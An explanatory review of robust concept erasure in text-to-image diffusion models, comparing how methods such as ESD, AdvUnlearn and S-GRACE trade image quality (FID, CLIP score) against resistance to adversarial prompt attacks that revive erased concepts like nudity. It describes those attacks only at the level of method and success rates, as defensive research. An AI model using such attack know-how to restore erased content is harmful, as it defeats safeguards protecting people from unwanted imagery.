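# How much image quality robust concept erasure costs in diffusion models, and whether the reported figures can be compared

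## What is robust concept erasure, and how is its cost measured?

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a parachute. Engineers do this after training, mostly by adjusting the model's weights for some minutes or hours, and aim to leave its other images unchanged. Erasure is robust if the concept stays gone even when someone runs a computer search for a prompt that brings it back. Robust methods tend to damage unrelated images. Most papers measure this damage with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the CLIP score, and report them alongside an attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that still produce the concept.

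The simpler safeguards work badly for a model whose weights are public. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in most of this research, was first released with a filter against explicit images that anyone with the code could switch off. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute, and the model can still produce explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a test set of 4,703 risky prompts, it produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The paper's own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes version 1.4 for 1,000 small steps, which reduced the count to 134.

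### From prompt to image

Three networks turn a prompt into a picture. The text encoder, taken from a model called CLIP, turns the words into vectors. The denoiser, a U-Net, starts from an array of random noise, much smaller than the finished picture, and works through a fixed number of steps, often 50. At each step, it predicts the noise in the array from the array itself, the step number and the text vectors, and the sampling program removes part of the predicted noise. After the last step, a decoder expands the array into pixels.

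The denoiser learned to do this in training, when developers added known noise to captioned images and adjusted the network's weights until its predictions matched that noise.

At generation time the program runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing,t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

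Here $x_t$ is the noisy array at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\alpha$ is a guidance scale above 1 (Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 in their quality tests). The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and ESD uses the same method with the sign of the bracketed term flipped.

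Nearly all the published figures are for one old generation of models, Stable Diffusion v1. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier erasure methods and the models for which each has test results or official code. Nineteen cover Stable Diffusion v1, five cover FLUX, a newer generator with a different design, and only one covers Stable Diffusion 3. The base model (the generator before erasure) is usually Stable Diffusion v1.4.

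### The ESD loss

ESD keeps two copies of the base model. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$. The other, with weights $\theta$, starts out identical and changes during fine-tuning so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)]\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

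In this formula, $c$ is a short text naming the concept to erase, such as "Van Gogh", and $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of erasure. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random noise and random steps, and the double bars with the small 2s denote the squared length of the difference. The target, in large round brackets, is the frozen model's prediction for an empty prompt minus the part that the concept would have added.

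Suppose that, in one coordinate of the prediction, the frozen model gives 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", so the concept contributes 0.3. The target becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 with $\eta = 1$ and 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7 with $\eta = 3$. Guidance then magnifies the change. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the base model's guided prediction was 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After a perfect fit at $\eta = 1$, it is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided the prediction for the empty prompt has not changed. Guidance therefore shifts the prediction away from Van Gogh about as much as it used to shift it towards him.

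The procedure needs no image dataset. In each training step, the copy under training partly denoises an image for the prompt $c$, the frozen copy makes its two predictions for the result, and the optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to bring the trained copy's prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues found that the effect depends on which weights are tuned. Tuning only the cross-attention layers, through which the text vectors enter the denoiser, removes a style when the prompt names it and leaves neighbouring styles mostly alone (ESD-x). Tuning the other layers removes the concept however the prompt is worded (ESD-u). They chose ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it.

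The formula refers only to the prompt $c$. *CRCE* (2025), a later erasure paper, identifies ESD's main limitation as a loss that ignores concepts both related and unrelated to the target. Erasure damaged other concepts even before anyone demanded robustness. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten everyday object classes one at a time, an image classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, as intended, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. In their nudity experiments, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in accuracy on object images grew from 7% to 34%.

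### Why optimised prompts bring the concept back

If an erased model draws a harmless landscape when the prompt is "Van Gogh", that is weak evidence that it has lost the ability to imitate him, because a diffusion model draws something coherent even for a string of random letters. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two things that erasure might do. It might redirect the text guidance so that the usual words lead elsewhere, while the ability to draw the concept remains in the weights. Or it might make the model unlikely to produce images of the concept under any input. They argue that ESD, which two of them helped invent, and similar methods mostly redirect the guidance.

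The evidence comes from testing the same erased models in several ways, across ten objects and three art styles. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier still detected the erased concept. UCE is a fast method that edits cross-attention weights using a formula, and STEREO is designed to be robust. UnlearnDiffAtk and Textual Inversion automatically search for an input that makes the model generate the erased concept again.

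| Method | Ordinary prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The four methods look almost equally good with ordinary prompts, but they differ more when an attack searches for inputs that bring the concept back. The reason may be that ESD's loss fits the denoiser's output for the text vectors of just one phrase. Many other text vectors led the base model to the same pictures, and fine-tuning on one phrase did not necessarily stop them from working.

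Lu and colleagues also ran a test that didn't involve searching for prompts. They let the base model run the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, then had the erased model finish the image. The concept came back in 42.7% of UCE's images and 37.8% of ESD-x's. The base model presumably accounts for some of that recovery, since the first steps already fix the rough layout, so the prompt searches are cleaner evidence that a concept survives erasure. Even so, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the base model ran ten steps, which is a reason not to treat resistance to prompts as proof that the concept is gone.

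### Robust erasure as a two-level problem

The standard remedy comes from work on image classifiers, where engineers harden a network by attacking it during training and teaching it to withstand the attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, brought this systematically to concept erasure under the name AdvUnlearn. They wrote the task as one optimisation nested in another:

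$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^{*} = \arg\min_{\|c' - c_{\text{e}}\|_0 \le k}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

The inner problem, on the right, keeps the model fixed and searches for a prompt. It starts from $c_{\text{e}}$, the text for the concept being erased, and considers variants $c'$ that differ from it in at most $k$ tokens, the word fragments that the text encoder reads. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when a variant makes the current model produce the concept, so $c^{*}$ is the most effective variant the search can find. The outer problem then keeps $c^{*}$ fixed and changes the weights to reduce the erasure loss $\ell_{\text{u}}$, which can be the ESD loss with $c^{*}$ in place of the original phrase. The search then starts again on the changed model. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds.

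The inner search makes robust methods slow. With 30 search steps per round, AdvUnlearn took 78.57 seconds a round on one graphics card, or about 22 hours for the whole run. A one-step search cut that to 12.13 seconds a round, but the finished model was somewhat easier to break. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the quality of the search. A low-compute search returns prompts that represent the concept poorly, and the outer step can only train away what the search has found. Their method, S-GRACE, uses the text encoder to measure which phrases are similar in meaning and guides the search accordingly. They report robust erasure in four minutes.

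In the outer step, most robust methods tune the denoiser, but AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE tune the text encoder, which has fewer weights and which users can transfer to another Stable Diffusion model. Robust methods also commonly add a retention penalty, a loss term that penalizes changes to what the model should keep, because the two-level problem above does not include one.

### Attack success rate

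Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts for which the erased model still produces the concept. A lower ASR means more robust erasure. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a detector assigns a score to each image produced under attack. If the only possible scores are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average score is the ASR.

Most measurements of robustness use the attacks P4D (2023), Ring-A-Bell (2023) and UnlearnDiffAtk (2024). *AEGIS* (2026), a robust erasure method, uses all three. Zhang and colleagues prefer UnlearnDiffAtk because P4D optimises the same loss that AdvUnlearn is trained on, which would make AdvUnlearn look more robust than it is. In their tests on nudity erasure, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 73.24% of prompts (its attack success rate, or ASR) against ESD, an ordinary erasure method.

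An ASR measures how one model holds up against one attack. AdvUnlearn's nudity model has an ASR of 21.13% under UnlearnDiffAtk, 39.44% under CCE and 3.52% under PEZ. For this reason, Li and colleagues define resistance as the highest ASR across all the attacks tried. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on how many attacks a team runs.

The measured ASR also depends on the detector. *AEGIS* and AdvUnlearn use the same three detectors: NudeNet for nudity, an image classifier fine-tuned on a collection of paintings for styles, and a ResNet-50 classifier for objects. All three make mistakes. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet gives too many false alarms for one category of body part. Li and colleagues warn that an attack may fool the detector without reviving the concept, so they also check that the image still matches the prompt. Small samples also make the ASR less precise.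 Zhang and colleagues tested objects with 50 prompts per class, so each prompt changes the ASR by two percentage points, and the difference between 4% and 8% is two images.

Some papers use ASR to mean something other than the success rate of an attack. The ASR in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compares how often a detector flags images before and after erasure, without any attack. For objects, *ActErase* (2026) computes its ASR from a classifier's accuracy before and after erasure. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) has a plain ASR column next to separate columns for UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D. The table above shows that nearly every method achieves a low rate on ordinary prompts, so only a rate measured under attack is evidence of robustness.

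### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID compares two piles of images without pairing any image with any other. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised it for an older family of image generators. Their program passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the outputs of its last pooling layer, 2,048 numbers per image. It then summarises each pile by the mean of those numbers and by their covariance, a table of how much each varies and which vary together. FID is the squared distance between the two bell curves that have these means and covariances:

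$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ refer to the real photographs and the generated images. For each set, $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and the score is 0 when both sets have the same mean and covariance.

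If each image is described by one number instead of 2,048, the covariance reduces to a variance and the formula to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the real photographs have mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the base model's images have mean 11 and standard deviation 2. The full formula gives a distance of 1 + (9 + 4 − 2√36) = 2. If erasure then moves the mean to 12 and reduces the standard deviation to 1, the distance becomes 4 + (9 + 1 − 2√9) = 8. Half of that increase comes from a change in what the images typically look like and half from the images becoming more alike, but the reported distance doesn't separate the two.

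FID compares a model's images with real photographs, not with the base model's images, so an erased model can score better than the base model. In this example, an erased model with mean 10.5 and standard deviation 2.5 would do so with a score of 0.5, even though erasure had altered its output. This also happens in practice. Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of 14.50 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 13.68 for ESD-u with nudity erased. They suspect that removing nudity made the model's images more similar to the reference photographs, which contain none. Erasure can therefore change the images considerably while FID stays the same.

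Heusel and colleagues tested FID by distorting photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the distortion increased. They chose to compare only means and covariances for practical reasons, so FID does not detect differences that change neither.

### CLIP score

FID takes no notice of prompts. If a program shuffled all the captions after the images were done, the FID would stay exactly the same. The CLIP score covers this gap. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and its developers trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web so that matching pairs get vectors pointing in similar directions. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

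$$\cos(v,c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\|v\|\,\|c\|}$$

A test averages this score over all its pairs of image and prompt, and higher is better. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for grading captions against photographs, whereas here it grades generated images against prompts. The paper showed that the score agreed with human graders better than earlier measures did. It also tested captions with one noun swapped for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. That is decent, but in about one case in eight the caption with the wrong main object scored at least as high.

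Papers report CLIP scores on different scales. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues saw only values from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. *Faster Diffusion* (2023), a paper on speeding up image generation, notes that some authors keep this factor and report values near 0.75, while others drop it and report values near 0.3. Erasure papers mostly drop it. Zhang and colleagues report 0.311 for the base model, while others, including Yin and colleagues, multiply by 100, which would make the same score 31.1. Gandikota and colleagues report 0.1592 for the same base model. Neither factor converts this to 0.311, so it can be compared only with other figures in their paper. Real photographs in that paper scored 0.1561 against their own captions, slightly less than the images from Stable Diffusion, so a high CLIP score is evidently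 weak evidence of realism.

### The COCO test

Both measures need prompts, and almost everyone takes them from COCO, a public set of photographs with short captions written by people. The tester draws thousands of captions, has the erased model make an image for each, computes the FID of these images against real COCO photographs, and averages the CLIP score over the image–caption pairs. The tester then does the same with the base model. The difference between the two models' scores is the reported loss of utility, where utility means how well an erased model still draws everything else. AdvUnlearn and *AEGIS* use 10,000 captions, *ActErase* and the original ESD paper use 30,000, and *FlowErase-OPD* uses either 10,000 or 30,000. FID is higher on smaller samples, which may partly explain why Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an FID of 16.70 in the AdvUnlearn paper and 14.50 in the ESD paper.

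The test, an average over COCO captions, is automatic and easy to run, and it spares researchers the awkward choice of which concepts to check. Li and colleagues say preservation should aim for the erased model and the base model to give similar images for the same input, both for concepts close to the erased one and for distant ones. The test doesn't measure this because it doesn't compare the two models' images with each other, and few COCO captions are close to the erased concept.

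In the AdvUnlearn paper, the base model has an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311. EraseDiff, another erasure method, had the worst image scores in the same tests, with an FID of 233.31 and a CLIP score of 0.180. Its nudity-erased model produced much the same image whatever the prompt, yet still had more than half of the base model's CLIP score, so a drop of 0.02 is larger than it looks. EraseDiff's ASR was 2.11%, a tenth of AdvUnlearn's.

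## How much image quality and prompt fidelity do robust methods give up?

Robustly erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 typically raises FID by one or two points from about 14 and lowers the CLIP score by one or two points from about 31. Erasing a painter's style usually does less damage, and the effect of erasing objects varies a lot. There is too little evidence to estimate the loss for newer generators. Teams report different scores for the same base model, so the safest figure is the change from the base model in the same paper. CLIP scores here are multiplied by 100.

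### Nudity

The broadest comparison comes from Yin and colleagues, who first posted it in October 2025 to introduce S-GRACE. On 30,000 COCO captions, their base model had an FID of 14.05 and a CLIP score of 31.34. To measure robustness, they generated one image for each of 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity and used NudeNet to detect exposed body parts. They tested the plain prompts and then repeated the test under three attacks (P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk). The table gives the average and highest percentage of images with exposed body parts across these four tests. Like S-GRACE, the methods R.A.C.E., RECE, Receler and CPE are designed to withstand attacks, while ESD is the ordinary method for comparison.

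| Method | Average ASR | Highest ASR | FID (change) | CLIP score (change) | Image scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 48.8 | 80.0 | 14.36 (+0.31) | 30.12 (−1.22) | measured |
| RECE | 39.8 | 65.5 | 14.45 (+0.40) | 30.95 (−0.39) | FID measured, CLIP copied |
| R.A.C.E. | 30.2 | 49.0 | 16.05 (+2.00) | 29.42 (−1.92) | measured |
| Receler | 25.3 | 42.3 | 14.10 (+0.05) | 31.02 (−0.32) | copied |
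| STEREO | 18.0 | 31.0 | 15.70 (+1.65) | 30.23 (−1.11) | copied |
| CPE | 17.8 | 37.3 | 13.89 (−0.16) | 31.19 (−0.15) | copied |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.4 | 21.1 | 15.04 (+0.99) | 29.30 (−2.04) | measured |
| S-GRACE | 8.8 | 14.8 | 15.01 (+0.96) | 29.44 (−1.90) | measured |

The last column matters because not all the figures come from the same source. Yin and colleagues reran a method when its published settings differed from theirs, and marked the result with an asterisk. Otherwise they copied the published figure. The ASRs also mix rerun and copied figures, and the settings behind the copied ones didn't always match. Receler's copied rate under Ring-A-Bell is 1.10%, which cannot come from 142 prompts because one success would be 0.70% and two would be 1.41%.

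CPE and Receler appear to lose almost no image quality or prompt fidelity, but the figures in both rows are copied. When Yin and colleagues measured Receler on six other concepts, its CLIP score fell by 0.47 to 0.92, more than the 0.32 in the table in each case. Both methods also add small modules to the denoiser. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) left CPE out of their comparison in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* because anyone with full access to the model can remove the module. For a model with public weights, this weakness is similar to that of the old safety filter, which users could switch off.

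The remaining methods change the model's own weights. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE each worsen FID by about one point and lower CLIP score by about two. R.A.C.E. worsens FID more and is easier to break, so these figures give little reason to choose it. RECE gives up little quality or fidelity, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeds against it on 65.5% of prompts, so it is hardly robust. Part of the loss comes from erasure itself, since ESD already loses 1.22 CLIP points. AdvUnlearn's FID is 0.68 worse than ESD's and its CLIP score is 0.82 lower, but its highest attack success rate is 21%, compared with 80% for ESD.

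STEREO has a higher FID and a worse ASR than S-GRACE in this table, but the table leaves out the CCE attack, which Yin and colleagues tested separately. CCE succeeded 5.63% of the time against STEREO, compared with 57.75% against AdvUnlearn, 59.86% against S-GRACE and 71.13% against R.A.C.E. So STEREO may well give up image quality in exchange for protection that isn't included in the averages.

### Other teams' measurements

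A newer comparison, *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested many of the same methods on 30,000 COCO captions, with the same prompts and starting noise for every model. Its base model had an FID of 14.0 and a CLIP score of 26.6, which is low because *VisualErase* used a larger CLIP network to compute it. The changes from the base model still agree closely with those of Yin and colleagues. Each cell gives the change in FID, then the change in CLIP score.

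| Method | Nudity, Yin | Nudity, Xiang | Van Gogh, Yin | Van Gogh, Xiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | +0.31 / −1.22 | −0.4 / −1.0 | +0.50 / −0.66 | +0.5 / −0.7 |
| RECE | +0.40 / −0.39 | +0.5 / −0.4 | −0.23 / +0.02 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | +0.99 / −2.04 | +1.4 / −2.5 | +0.01 / −0.27 | +0.1 / −0.4 |
| STEREO | +1.65 / −1.11 | +1.7 / −1.3 | +2.14 / −0.58 | +1.8 / −0.6 |

This agreement is closer than the absolute scores would suggest. Both teams may have downloaded some of the same published models, so it is stronger evidence that the measurements are consistent than that repeating the erasure from scratch would give similar results. *BARRIER* (2026) also reports consistent figures for AdvUnlearn on nudity, with changes of +1.71 in FID and −2.06 in CLIP score. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports larger CLIP losses, 2.09 for ESD and 3.49 for AdvUnlearn, but the order is the same.

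Two methods in Xiang and colleagues' table also show why both scores are needed. SalUn, which retrains only the weights most closely tied to the concept, produced no nudity under six of their seven attacks, but its FID rose by 17.1. MACE, an ordinary method that rewrites cross-attention weights, improved its FID by 1.2 but its CLIP score fell by 2.4, so FID alone would suggest that MACE had made the model better.

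Their own method, VisualErase, trains the denoiser on pairs of images, one with the concept and an edited copy without it. For nudity, it raised FID by 1.5 and left the CLIP score unchanged, with an ASR of at most 0.1% under all seven attacks. One of these attacks, TINA+, uses no text and succeeded 47.5% of the time against STEREO. These results come from the team that developed both VisualErase and TINA+. If other teams can reproduce them, robust erasure need not reduce prompt fidelity on ordinary captions. The erased model also sometimes paints a blur over a body instead of clothes, and tests on COCO captions will rarely reveal this flaw.

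STEREO may degrade the model's images more than either score suggests. Chatthee and colleagues compared each erased model's images with those of the original model, using 5,000 COCO captions and a measure called CMMD. Like FID, CMMD measures the distance between two sets of images, but it uses CLIP's image features and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. After nudity erasure, the distance was 4.05 for UCE, 13.94 for ESD and 139.47 for STEREO. STEREO's distance was ten times ESD's, although their FIDs in Yin and colleagues' table differ by only 1.34. FID can miss this kind of difference because it doesn't compare the two models' images with each other.

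### What one point looks like

The AdvUnlearn paper comes closest to showing what a difference in FID looks like. Zhang and colleagues first added adversarial training directly to ESD, with nothing to protect other images. FID rose from 16.70 to 26.48, and their sample images for harmless prompts look clearly less realistic than the base model's, so a rise of about ten points is easy to see. Robust nudity erasure typically raises FID by about one or two points, which a person looking at a few images might not notice.

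A higher FID doesn't always mean worse pictures, because FID here measures resemblance to COCO's everyday photographs, and a polished or painterly look raises it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DreamShaper, a popular community version of Stable Diffusion, scored 23.01, over six points higher than v1.4, though people presumably use it because they like how its images look. FLUX.1-dev, a much newer and larger generator, scored 21.32 on 10,000 captions in *EraseAnything++* (2026).

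Two failed versions of S-GRACE give a rough scale for the CLIP score. Yin and colleagues switched off one part of the training loss at a time, and both resulting models stopped producing coherent images, with an FID of about 90 and CLIP scores of 16.04 and 16.70. Like EraseDiff, these useless models kept about half of the base model's score, so the usable range below the base model is about 15 points, not 31. A two-point loss is about an eighth of that range. It could come from one ruined image in eight or from a slight drift away from the prompt in every image. A user would notice the difference, but the average score would be the same.

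### Styles, objects and broader concepts

The loss in image quality and prompt fidelity depends heavily on what is being erased. The next table covers one painter and four objects, again with the change in FID followed by the change in CLIP score. Yin and colleagues measured all of these scores themselves.

| Concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn | R.A.C.E. | RECE | Receler | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
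| Van Gogh | +0.50 / −0.66 | +0.01 / −0.27 | +1.10 / −0.61 | −0.23 / +0.02 | +1.02 / −0.47 | −0.18 / −0.12 |
| Tench (a fish) | −0.83 / −1.04 | +0.16 / −0.38 | +2.91 / −1.95 | −0.28 / −0.31 | +0.02 / −0.49 | +0.56 / −1.02 |
| Church | −0.83 / −1.04 | +0.89 / −0.52 | +4.98 / −1.73 | +1.23 / −0.03 | +1.60 / −0.60 | +1.92 / −1.08 |
| Parachute | +3.74 / −1.54 | +0.80 / −0.48 | +5.88 / −2.34 | +0.71 / −0.11 | +0.80 / −0.57 | +1.74 / −0.63 |
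| Garbage truck | +4.12 / −2.06 | +0.57 / −0.47 | +12.08 / −3.87 | +0.88 / −0.56 | +2.32 / −0.92 | +1.79 / −0.69 |

ESD has exactly the same scores for church and tench, which is so unlikely that one pair is probably a copying mistake.

Erasing Van Gogh's style usually does little harm to image quality or prompt fidelity. AdvUnlearn's average ASR for his style is 1.5% and S-GRACE's is 0%, and neither method loses more than 0.3 CLIP points. S-GRACE does similarly well on Picasso, the only other painter in its paper: FID falls by 0.62, the CLIP score falls by 0.06, and the average ASR is 1%. STEREO is the exception, with a copied FID 2.14 above the base model's for Van Gogh, a larger increase than for nudity. In another sign that nudity is harder to erase, Zhang and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn worked well for styles and objects when it tuned only the first layer of the text encoder, but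 had to tune many more layers for nudity.

When the erased concept is an object, the loss of quality and fidelity depends more on the method than on the object. After erasing garbage trucks, R.A.C.E. has an FID of 26.13 and loses about a quarter of the usable CLIP range. It is very robust, with an average ASR of 1.5%, but S-GRACE reaches 0% and Receler 0.5% with a small fraction of the damage. ESD also does badly on garbage trucks and parachutes, so erasing an object can do a lot of damage even without adversarial training.

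The damage R.A.C.E. does to prompt fidelity evidently has little to do with how broad the erased concept is, even though erasing a narrow concept should affect few prompts. Yin and colleagues tested two narrow concepts, "Mickey Mouse standing in front of Cinderella Castle" and a flamingo in a snowy mountain landscape. Both S-GRACE and R.A.C.E. reduced the ASR to zero. On 1,000 COCO captions, R.A.C.E. lost 3.88 and 4.00 CLIP points, as much as it lost for garbage trucks, while S-GRACE lost 0.11 and 0.31.

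Famous people are another common target. Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift with three methods. ESD looks harmless, since it lowered FID by 1.0 and CLIP score by only 0.1, but P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk each recovered her likeness 98% of the time. STEREO stopped every text-based attack, but it raised FID by 4.3 and lowered CLIP score by 2.0, a larger loss than when they used it to erase nudity. VisualErase kept both scores within 0.2 of the base model's, and no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. Xiang and colleagues attribute some of those successes to false positives from the face detector.

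Robust methods show the worst trade-offs on violence and illegal activity. For violence, R.A.C.E. raised FID by 4.89 and lowered the CLIP score by 2.19, yet UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 68% of prompts. S-GRACE reduced that to 37.62%, while raising FID by 1.95 and lowering the CLIP score by 1.49. For illegal activity, S-GRACE raised FID by 3.23 and lowered the CLIP score by 1.70, and UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 73.47% of prompts. Yin and colleagues say that complete erasure of these two concepts remains an open problem. Weak erasure with a visible loss of image quality and prompt fidelity is perhaps to be expected for "illegal activity", which covers scenes with almost nothing in common.

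### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different text encoder from v1.4, and its developers filtered explicit images out of the training data. *AEGIS* has the most useful figures for this model, and reports a base FID of 16.15 and a CLIP score of 31.5. When used to erase nudity, Receler raised FID by 3.57 and lowered the CLIP score by 2.2, while AdvUnlearn raised FID by 3.58 and lowered the CLIP score by 1.3. Both methods gave up substantial image quality and prompt fidelity, yet UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against them 61.23% and 58.45% of the time, respectively.

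The AEGIS method itself did better, raising FID by 0.93 and lowering the CLIP score by 0.6, with an ASR of 26.76%. On v1.4, the changes were similar, at 0.73 and 0.8, but the ASR was only 8.45%. AEGIS therefore protected v2.1 less well for a similar loss of image quality and prompt fidelity. The results for Van Gogh and church follow the same pattern. No method in the v2.1 comparison raised FID by more than 1.14 for either concept, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS on 28% of Van Gogh prompts and 16% of church prompts, compared with 12% and 6% on v1.4. A small loss of quality on v2.1 may simply mean that the concept wasn't thoroughly erased.

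Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to only the first of the two text encoders in SDXL, a larger model. On 4,703 risky prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 11.33% to 5.42%, and the CLIP score fell from 35.94 to 35.67. ESD barely changed either number. The drop in CLIP score is small, but these were ordinary prompts with no attack, and the table doesn't report FID. The results cover only mild erasure on SDXL, so how much quality robust erasure gives up remains an open question.

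### Moving an erased text encoder to another model

AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both test how well their nudity-erased text encoders transfer to Stable Diffusion v1.5 and two community models, DreamShaper and Protogen. The attack success rates (ASRs) are for UnlearnDiffAtk, before and after the erased encoder replaces the original.

| Model | AdvUnlearn: ASR | FID / CLIP change | S-GRACE: ASR | FID / CLIP change |
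|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 (source) | 100 → 21.1 | +2.64 / −2.1 | 100 → 12.7 | +0.96 / −1.9 |
| SD v1.5 | 95.7 → 16.2 | +2.41 / −2.2 | 95.7 → 22.7 | −1.63 / −0.6 |
| DreamShaper | 90.1 → 61.3 | +4.39 / −1.7 | 90.1 → 44.0 | −1.44 / −1.0 |
| Protogen | 83.1 → 43.0 | +3.84 / −1.6 | 83.1 → 23.2 | −2.16 / −0.7 |

AdvUnlearn's encoder performs about the same on v1.5 as on v1.4, a very similar model. On the community models, it reduces image quality more and protects less. DreamShaper's FID rises from 23.01 to 27.40 and Protogen's from 20.63 to 24.47, while UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeds against DreamShaper on most prompts. Zhang and colleagues say the encoder doesn't significantly sacrifice utility on these models, which seems generous when FID rises by around four points.

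S-GRACE's encoder made FID worse on v1.4 but improved it on the other three models, including the nearly identical v1.5. The v1.5 scores (12.27 and 30.75) are closer to those of a less robust S-GRACE setting on v1.4 (11.98 and 30.97) than to the headline result. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, and I would not read these figures as evidence that transplanting the encoder improves images.

The same trick partly works on FLUX, which encodes each prompt with two text encoders, CLIP and T5. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), replacing FLUX.1-dev's CLIP encoder with one that had nudity erased cut nudity in its images by nearly half and left the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions unchanged. The rest probably remains because T5 still gives the model the whole prompt. Diff-Q, another method that edits the text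 encoder, had little effect on FLUX.

### FLUX

FLUX replaces the U-Net with a transformer and learns a more direct path from noise to image. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) has the most complete set of attack results for FLUX, using the fast version, FLUX.1 Schnell. On 30,000 COCO captions, the base model had an FID of 21.98 and a CLIP score of 31.33.

| Method | Nudity left, average (%) | FID change | CLIP change |
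|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 50.8 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| EraseAnything | 30.8 | +1.25 | −0.56 |
| DVE | 28.0 | +1.91 | −1.17 |
| FlowErase-RL | 8.7 | −0.71 | +1.24 |

The paper calls the first column an attack success rate (ASR), but it compares detections before and after erasure, like the ASR in *FlowErase-OPD*. On ordinary risky prompts, NudeNet found 602 exposed body parts before erasure and 53 after FlowErase-RL, so the reported rate is 8.8%. The average covers those prompts and six sets of attack prompts.

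The first three rows show the usual trade-off, in which methods that remove more nudity lose more image quality and prompt fidelity. FlowErase-RL seems to be an exception, since both image scores improve. However, it trains the model by reinforcement learning with a reward that includes the CLIP score itself, partly on prompts from COCO. A higher CLIP score on COCO captions is therefore expected, and it is poor evidence that the erasure did no damage. The FID is stronger evidence because the method doesn't optimise it directly.

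FID varies much more when the same method erases objects from FLUX. Across ten objects, it ranges from 4.70 below the base model, for garbage trucks, to 7.47 above it, for petrol pumps. Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with FlowErase-RL did far more damage, raising FID from 34.86 to 56.38 and lowering the CLIP score from 33.11 to 28.35. The paper suggests that the smaller model is more fragile. That is plausible, but the untouched base model's FID of 34.86 is more than twice what other teams report, so the test itself may be part of the cause.

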